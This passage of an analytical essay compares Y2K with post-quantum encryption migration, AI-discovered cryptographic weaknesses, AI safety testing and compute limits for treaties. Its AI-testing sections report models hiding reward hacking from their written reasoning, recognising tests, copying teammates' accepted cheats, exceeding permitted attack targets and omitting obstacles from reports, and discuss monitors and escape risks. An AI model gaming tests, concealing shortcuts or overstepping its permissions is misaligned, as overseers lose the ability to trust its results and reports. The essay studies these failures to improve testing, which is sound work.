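| 10 years | 15 years | 15 years | 10 years' worth |
| 10 years | 7 years | 5 years | 12 years' worth |

The third row uses the middle of two official ranges. NIST estimates that the new methods could take 10 to 20 years to spread through the technology in use, and GAO cites experts who expect the machine in 10 to 20 years. The last row assumes the machine arrives within five years. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft consider this possible. Five of those 12 years of data have already been sent, so even an instant migration would not protect them.

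The inequality treats *z* as a known number, although it is the least certain of the three. The inequality also fits signatures less well than encryption, because a forged signature does harm only while people still trust the old keys. For most signatures, it is enough to finish the replacement before there is a quantum computer that can break the old keys.

### Deadlines and progress

Governments and companies have had to choose their own deadlines for replacing encryption, whereas Y2K came with a fixed date. The executive order sets dates for the most important federal systems. NIST's general plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that NIST will first discourage the old methods and then forbid them under its standards. *NSA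 urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes an earlier deadline for national security systems.

| Who | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| American national security systems | New equipment meets the post-quantum rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Whole company migrates | 2029 |
| Most important American federal systems | New key establishment | End of 2030 |
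| Most important American federal systems | New signatures | End of 2031 |
| Anyone following NIST's standards | Old methods no longer allowed | After 2035 |

Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, Coker reports.

Progress is very uneven. GAO examined 24 federal agencies and found that none had fully carried out three basic preparations: obtaining experts, setting up a way to list where they used encryption and estimate the cost of replacing it, and planning tests of the new methods. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since. An agency can list its own systems without anyone else's cooperation, so much of this delay looks like the ordinary bad management of the Y2K years rather than a coordination problem.

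Web traffic has switched much faster. Cloudflare, which handles connections for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic it received from people, rather than automated programs, used post-quantum key establishment. As with TLS 1.3, a few companies control the main browsers and many of the servers, and their users didn't have to do anything.

### Using the old and new methods together

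Many of these connections are hybrids. The browser and the website agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the two into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. ML-KEM is there to resist quantum computers, and the elliptic curve is kept in case cryptographers have misjudged ML-KEM.

Cryptographers have misjudged a scheme's security before. In July 2022, NIST named SIKE, which used neither factoring nor lattices, as one of four candidates for further study. Researchers had been studying the idea behind it for eleven years. By the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had broken the version meant to provide NIST's basic level of security, using a program that ran for about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

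Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but only alongside an elliptic-curve key exchange, so breaking SIKE wasn't enough to read any of that traffic.

A hybrid is different from keeping the old method available as an alternative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone breaks the old method and an independent 5% chance that someone breaks the new one. A hybrid fails only if both break, a 0.5% chance. If a website accepts either method, and an attacker can force a connection to use the weaker one, the chance of failure is 14.5%.

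Hybrids need more computing power, and NIST warns that their added complexity can create security risks. Organisations will also have to remove the older algorithm eventually. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American classified systems and breaks foreign codes, doesn't require hybrids in national security systems, but Germany's information security agency recommends them.

### What AI systems found in late 2026

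On 16 November 2026, Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results that one of its AI models had found about lattices. It published them on 30 November. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment concludes that the results do not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

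The most prominent result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with lattice size than experts had thought possible. An attack like this can still need too many steps to be practical at the sizes people use. For example, a method that takes 1,000 × *n*² steps is about a hundred times slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps at *n* = 10 (100,000 steps against 1,024), but over a thousand times faster at *n* = 30.

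ML-KEM is too small for the new attack to improve on earlier ones. Even against its weakest version, the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The new attack's advantage appears when each component gets larger, but the standards gain strength by adding more components of the same size.

CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon, and thinks the important question is whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. The results have also made Anthropic a little less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, though it still rates both standards among the strongest available, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Unstructured lattices now look stronger,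 because Anthropic found no better attack on them and some of its other results support their security.

None of this was a reason to stop migrating. CIRG pointed out that a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so a delay would leave people using the weaker systems for longer. The recommended response stayed much the same. CIRG advised choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and standardising more alternatives even if they are less efficient.

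On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in some encryption now in use. This discovery was more urgent than the previous one, and much harder to assess because the agencies did not say which methods were weak. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately.

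A day later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and called for reassessing how long the old encryption would remain adequate. It also promised a faster timetable, about five weeks after publishing the last one.

In Mosca's inequality, *z* had always meant the wait for a quantum computer. If a weakness can be exploited with an ordinary computer, *z* is the time until an attacker finds it, which could be much shorter. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that widely used elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He maintains encryption software for the programming language Go, so his guess is informed, but neither the government nor the companies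 have confirmed it.

If he is right, many hybrids have lost some of their backup protection, since they usually pair ML-KEM with one of these curves. They would still be safe as long as ML-KEM remains unbroken. But the earlier figure of 0.5% assumed that the two methods would fail independently, and AI systems are now searching for faults in both. If the old method had a 50% chance of failing whenever the new one did, the hybrid's chance of failure would be 2.5%.

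On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had been several years away from migrating their own systems, but they moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They evidently took the problem seriously, though they also had an obvious interest in appearing to do so.

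### Publishing a weakness or keeping it secret

Anthropic published the lattice results, and outside experts could explain within a day why nobody needed to panic. But for the other weaknesses, the companies restricted access and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

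The companies' joint statement announced no pause in their cryptography research, but Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut that research down and had proposed that any future work require security clearances and give the agency a first look at the findings. Soghoian (2026) recounts this in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and calls ordering such research to stop both unwise and unworkable.

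Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, argued in Fortune that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, someone less friendly may find the same weakness and tell no one. Cryptographers have also traditionally trusted a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. SIKE is an example of what can happen when they haven't tried hard enough.

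The case for secrecy starts from the difference in speed between attack and defence. An attacker might use a published method within days, while a large organisation needs years to replace its encryption. Publication would also expose traffic that attackers have already recorded, which no later repair can protect. And the owners of vulnerable systems don't strictly need the details, because the replacements already exist and a warning is enough to tell them to hurry. A pause goes further, on the reasoning that a method nobody has discovered can't leak or be stolen. (That only works if nobody else discovers it.)

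This example uses invented numbers to show where the two sides differ. Suppose publishing a weakness lets attackers use it immediately and gets owners to replace their systems within three years. With only a vague warning, owners take five years, but attackers have to find the weakness themselves. If they have a chance *p* of finding it in any year, they have an average of 5 − (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)/(−ln(1 − *p*)) years to attack before the owners finish.

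| Attackers' chance of finding it each year | Average exposure with a warning only | Exposure after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 years | 3 years |
| 36% | 3.0 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 3 years |

Publication is better than secrecy only when others are likely to rediscover the weakness. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that rediscovery may be quite easy, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. The announcement may have made it easier still by telling everyone that there is something to find. But the model leaves out two reasons for secrecy. It ignores recorded traffic, and it treats all attackers alike, when publication would help ordinary criminals as well as the few states able to make such a discovery themselves.

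The numbers are also based on the assumption that a vague warning slows the owners down by two years, but it may instead send them in the wrong direction. Valsorda thought that RSA and a larger elliptic curve might do as a stopgap, while Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that all RSA and elliptic-curve encryption was affected. Tsai (2026) collects their comments and several others in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. An organisation that can't tell who is right may replace equipment that could have waited, much as companies spent money checking harmless chips before 2000. Soghoian fears a Y2K-style upgrade without the years of planning and testing. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, the conflicting warnings had already rattled markets by 5 December.

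A fairer criticism may be that the wrong people control the secrecy. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into other people's, so it has reason to want to see a new weakness first and to delay sharing it. Soghoian would rather have independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk, with NIST speaking for the government. The attack methods would stay secret, but the public would get an assessment from people with less to gain. Anthropic's lattice results went through a similar process, with two weeks of private review before publication, but they were much less dangerous to release.

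Better engineering could make either choice less harmful. CIRG recommends agile systems, which let operators quickly replace a single encryption method without rebuilding everything around it. Suppose owners could switch within three months of publication, or within six months of a vague warning. With a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, publication would leave them exposed for three months, while a warning alone would leave them exposed for about five days on average. Both are far shorter than the years of exposure in the table, and the owners could use the same design again when the next diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

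## Whether AI can be tested as computers were for Y2K

The LessWrong post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* presents Y2K as an encouraging precedent for people worried about AI, because people found a dangerous fault, repaired it before a deadline and avoided disaster. The post draws on Thomas's history of Y2K and contrasts Y2K with the COVID pandemic, for which the writer gives humanity "a solid F". The writer fears that the race to build AGI will be another international coordination problem and hopes it will go more like Y2K than the pandemic.

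Several readers tried to explain why Y2K had gone better than COVID. They weren't discussing AI, but most of their explanations also suggest ways that Y2K differs from AI. One was that the Y2K bug didn't adapt, so a bank that had finished its repairs didn't have to worry about a new variant. Another was that the problem had a definite end date. Readers also noted that anyone could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen if they did nothing, which one reader thought must have been the decisive factor.

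Another reader pointed out that organisations had about three years to make their Y2K repairs and had to make each one only once, whereas governments had about three weeks to respond to COVID and then had to keep their measures going indefinitely. The reader guessed that each computer system needed only a few days or weeks of work. Someone replied that Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar for the consultants who worked on General Motors' European systems. The job was bigger than the reader thought, but people could still finish it.

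One explanation, suggested by a reader, is that computer specialists could deal with most of Y2K, whereas COVID required everyone to change their behaviour. This is more hopeful for AI because only a few companies build the most capable AI, so even fewer people would have to act than in the 1990s.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| | Y2K | Internet protocols | Encryption | Advanced AI |
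|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do engineers know how the fault works? | Yes | Yes for IPv4, but not at first for TLS 1.3 | Yes for the quantum threat, but few know the newest weaknesses | Only partly |
| Can they rehearse the failure safely? | Yes, by changing a date | Mostly, in trials with real users | Partly, by attacking small keys | Partly, but a model may recognise the test |
| Is there a deadline? | Yes, set by the calendar | Only if someone sets one | Governments set one, but attackers may be ready sooner | None that anyone knows |
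| Does the fault adapt? | No | No | Attackers find better methods | Yes, training can change or hide it |
| Does each owner bear the loss? | Mostly | Partly | Partly, since customers lose too | No, a catastrophe could harm everyone |
| Do repairs last? | Yes, except for windowing | Mostly | Until someone finds a better attack | Uncertain, since each new model may behave differently |
| Do repairs spread easily? | Yes, once tools became cheap | Quickly for TLS 1.3, slowly for IPv6 | Quickly in browsers, slowly elsewhere | Only if other developers can use and afford them |

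People can make up for some of AI's disadvantages by agreement. They can set a deadline, as the ARPANET's managers did, or impose penalties, as Visa did. Testing is harder to fix this way, because even if every AI company sincerely promised to test its models thoroughly, the companies would still need tests that work.

AI faults can also spread between tasks and between models, unlike the two-digit dates behind Y2K, which stayed the same while programmers looked for them. In experiments described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit flaws in their training. They could apply what they had learned to new tasks, and researchers could teach it to other models. The exploits became more frequent as the models became more capable.

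### How a penalty can hide a fault

If developers penalise the signs of a fault during training, they may end up with fewer signs and just as much of the fault.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

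During training, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 888 and left out 112. By the end there would be 1,260, of which it would have mentioned 801 and left out 459. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a 10% improvement, even though the total had risen and the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

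The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google offers to the public, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

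The Y2K equivalent would be a programmer who stopped a payroll program from printing error messages but did not fix the dates. Anyone else could have found the mistake by setting the clock forward and checking the payslips. AI developers can check a model's behaviour as well as its reasoning, but its behaviour in tests has become harder to interpret.

### When a model recognises the test

A payroll program with its clock set to 31 December 1999 couldn't detect that the year was really 1997, but AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, often recognised tests.

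OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned evaluation in its reasoning much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

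A well-aligned model might recognise a test and behave as it always does, so recognising a test isn't a fault in itself. But a faulty model might behave well only because it recognised the test, and both models would get the same score.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound model passes every test, while a faulty one passes all the tests it recognises as tests and fails 5% of the rest. The new model passes all 100 tests it is given.

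| Share of tests a faulty model would recognise | Chance that a faulty model passes all 100 | Chance that this model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8% | 7% |
| 90% | 61% | 38% |
| 99% | 95% | 49% |

A perfect score is excellent evidence that a model is sound if a faulty model would recognise none of the tests, but almost no evidence if it would recognise 99% of them. At 90%, the developer would need about ten times as many tests to be as confident as if a faulty model would recognise none, and the extra tests would help only if they included some that a faulty model would not recognise.

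Nobody knows which row applies. Counting how often a model mentions tests may underestimate how often it recognises them, especially for Astra, which writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks it is safe to assume that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, which shows only that signs of recognition became more common. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and he counts this as a decline because he expects the tests to become more misleading. This view is better supported, since a score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model is better at spotting the test.

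Developers can and should make tests more realistic. But people worry most about a very capable system having a real opportunity to escape human control. Chrysler could give its plant the exact input that would cause trouble and lose a few hours of production. An AI developer can only imitate the opportunity to escape, because a real one would be too dangerous.

### When agents see each other's work

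Testing one system at a time can miss what happens when several work together. During Y2K preparations, a factory's own tests couldn't show whether it could still exchange data with its suppliers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a larger effect of this kind among AI agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test cases. If they couldn't complete the task, they were supposed to stop and explain why. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer it required. Vaid counted 20,111 agents across 17 experiments, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

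Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated. After seeing a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated.

A low rate of cheating among single agents could therefore be falsely reassuring. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the agents that see it will probably copy it.

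Small changes in the test also had a large effect on how often agents cheated. Of 68 agents shown a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, even though they worked alone. Of 68 team members that saw an empty file and no such sentence, 4 cheated. A developer would therefore estimate a cheating rate of 44% from the first set-up but 6% from the second.

In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. If Vaid had tested only the second problem, the networks would have looked safe.

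The results also depended on which model was used. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but it may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments show that a developer can get a badly wrong answer by testing each agent on its own. They don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the problems were all programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. Vaid suggests letting agents see one another's graded work during tests, which is a straightforward part of the remedy. Covering every combination of instructions, models and teammates that agents might meet later is much harder.

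### What developers can still find

Testing uncovers faults, which developers can then reduce. After a real incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, although Astra's result is less convincing because it tends to recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

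OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation on each such model before its own staff can use it, and can block that use based on the result. It then monitors complete runs, including the written reasoning. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI can rely on written reasoning for much longer, but he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

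Tools for reading a model's internal activity may eventually do more. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers and then turns the results back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate the numbers in between into readable text. Earlier tools produced complicated results that researchers still had to interpret. A readable translation could help them find a shortcut that a model never mentions in its written reasoning.

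Such tools are becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how models work internally. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

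This is a sensible response to an urgent problem, but both teams are trying to detect faults in systems they can't yet fully explain. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. If developers started training models to produce reassuring translations, they might repeat Google's mistake at a deeper level.

Estimates of how many embedded chips would fail were still at least 2,000 times too high in early 1999, so Y2K testing was also less reliable than its admirers suggest. AI tests could also exaggerate the danger, since researchers often design them to provoke misbehavior. The Y2K overestimates wasted money, but if AI tests underestimate the danger, someone could release a dangerous system.

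### Which parts of the comparison hold up

The Y2K argument for sharing what testers learn also applies well to AI, because AI companies could easily repeat one another's work too. Sharing already works in some places. For example, Vaid took the programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a public collection built by other researchers, and could put the effort into varying what the agents saw instead.

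Quiggin's advice to repair systems after they fail works only for mild, reversible faults, and loss of control is neither mild nor easily reversed. When TLS 1.3 broke connections, Google withdrew it and the damage stopped. An AI company can similarly correct a model after finding that it leaves obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 Astra left them out more often than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in its coding agent, Codex, by adding instructions.

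AI testing is harder to finish than Y2K work was. Once a company had expanded the years in its dates to four digits, it could stop worrying about them, but an AI company has to test each new model again. A method that worked on the last model may fail on one that writes down less of its reasoning. AI is closer to encryption, where a method can survive years of study and still fail, as SIKE did. Unlike an encryption method, though, an AI model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

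Y2K is weak support for treating AI risk as only a coordination problem. By the 1990s engineers knew how to find and fix date errors, so much of the remaining work was getting people to do it. AI companies could cooperate perfectly and still not know whether a model that had passed all their tests was safe, and that uncertainty is also a reason for them to hold back.

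## What an agreement to limit AI needs from engineers

Governments or companies that can't tell whether a model is safe could agree to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train it. They would still have to settle what the limit covers, how to measure it, how to detect a breach and what to do about one. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

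MIRI's draft treaty goes into far more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication.)

| What the parties must settle | One possible answer | What engineers have to work out |
|---|---|---|
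| What to limit | Training runs above 10^24 operations | What a model could do after that much training |
| How to measure it | Count every operation in the run | What belongs to a single run |
| How to detect a breach | Track chips and inspect the sites that hold them | How to tell a banned run from permitted work |
| How to respond | Cut off the violator's supply of chips | How soon the violator could gain a dangerous lead |

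Governments have to choose the limit and the penalty, because both depend on how much risk people will accept, but they need technical estimates to choose sensibly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft calls the race towards superintelligence a coordination problem. That fairly describes why countries might want a treaty, but much of what they would have to put in it is engineering.

### Counting the operations

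A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer uses the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Using a parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more. A training run therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only the ones it uses.

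This formula covers the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Developers can use a great deal of computing in this stage, so a limit that excluded it would leave a large loophole. The parties would also have to decide whether to count the computing used for failed experiments or by another model to write training text.

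A big advantage of counting operations is that outsiders can estimate how many a given set of chips could perform. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of 10^26 operations takes 29,000 chips about 100 days. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 takes 290 chips for the same time, and one at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 takes three.

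### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. It combines the results of many tests to put models on a single capability scale. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, multiplying the computing by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 to the score. Better methods raised the best models' scores by 0.297 a year, equivalent to multiplying the computing by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

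Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that number falls by a factor of six each year. After two years, the capability would take 10^26/6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, operations, which is less than 3% of the computing that a limit of 10^26 allows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100 chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
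| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 50 times | 4 × 10^22 | 12 |

The first and last rows are the ends of the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible, so the central estimate is very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes the older estimate used in the second row and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. If that trend continues and efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, a run that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.6 million in two years.

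The calculation also assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help much more at large scale. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A low limit might therefore last longer than the table suggests. But efficiency could also improve faster as AI does more of the research.

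This problem already exists. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply there points out that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

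California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for covered models at 10^26 operations, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, the lower threshold offsets about 15 months of progress, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 about two and a half years.

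Negotiating a limit may take years. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. Sixfold gains every year for nine years would cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about ten million. Extending the trend that far is unreliable, but a limit chosen at the start of such talks would probably be useless by the end.

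*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. This seems better than fixing a number in a treaty, though the agency would need to know how efficient the best methods are, which developers usually keep secret. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on AI algorithms. That addresses the cause of the problem but would be much harder to police, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

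### Limiting what a model can do

Some people would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing behind them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives a 50% probability to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 80%, the loss is 0.22. Perplexity is another way to express the same measure.

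Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own test data (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times faster than before. At that rate, getting from 0.732 to Pachocki's range would take two and a half to four months.

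Companies can't directly compare their published losses, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they will report losses of 0.80 and 0.64 per token. Davidmanheim argues that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a common limit than OpenAI's. Engineers can largely fix this by measuring loss on the same documents and dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

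Kaplan has three more serious objections. The first is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows figures reported by 机器之心, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

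A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it isn't always clear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

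The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can encourage reward hacking. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Those with stronger pretraining scored better on an automated check for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest (lower is better). He calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the strongest model was also the best at recognising tests. But OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

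Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model, including the effects of reinforcement learning; tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people still are. This set is better for deciding when to slow down but harder to turn into a treaty, because a country can't use a finished model's score to stop the training run that produced it.

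The index is harder to fake than loss, because a developer that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie. But the developer could keep a stronger version for its own use, so outsiders would need to test unreleased models too. Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect sudden accelerations in simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend combining it with other evidence.

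### What each kind of check can miss

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups verification methods by whether they rely on oversight, mathematical or technical proof, or infrastructure, and says that the methods vary in maturity. A treaty would probably need several of them, because each leaves different gaps.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How ready it is |
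|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the records began | Makers keep sales records, but nobody has a complete register |
| Inspections | How many chips a site holds and what they are doing | Undeclared sites and false logs | Arms inspectors have decades of experience, but little of it with AI |
| Monitoring of data centres | Power use from outside, chip activity from inside | Small sites, and the purpose of the work | Usable for large sites, but secure devices on chips need more work |
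| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and falsified records | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Governments could protect and pay them now |

MIRI's draft relies mainly on chips. Member countries would locate existing ones, track new ones from production and monitor how their owners use them. The draft calls this practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and the most advanced AI needs thousands of them. That is true today, but if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in two years 800 older chips, such as H100s, could do what now takes 29,000. Each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Running 29,000 of them takes roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but 800 would need only about one megawatt, which could easily pass for a factory's power use.

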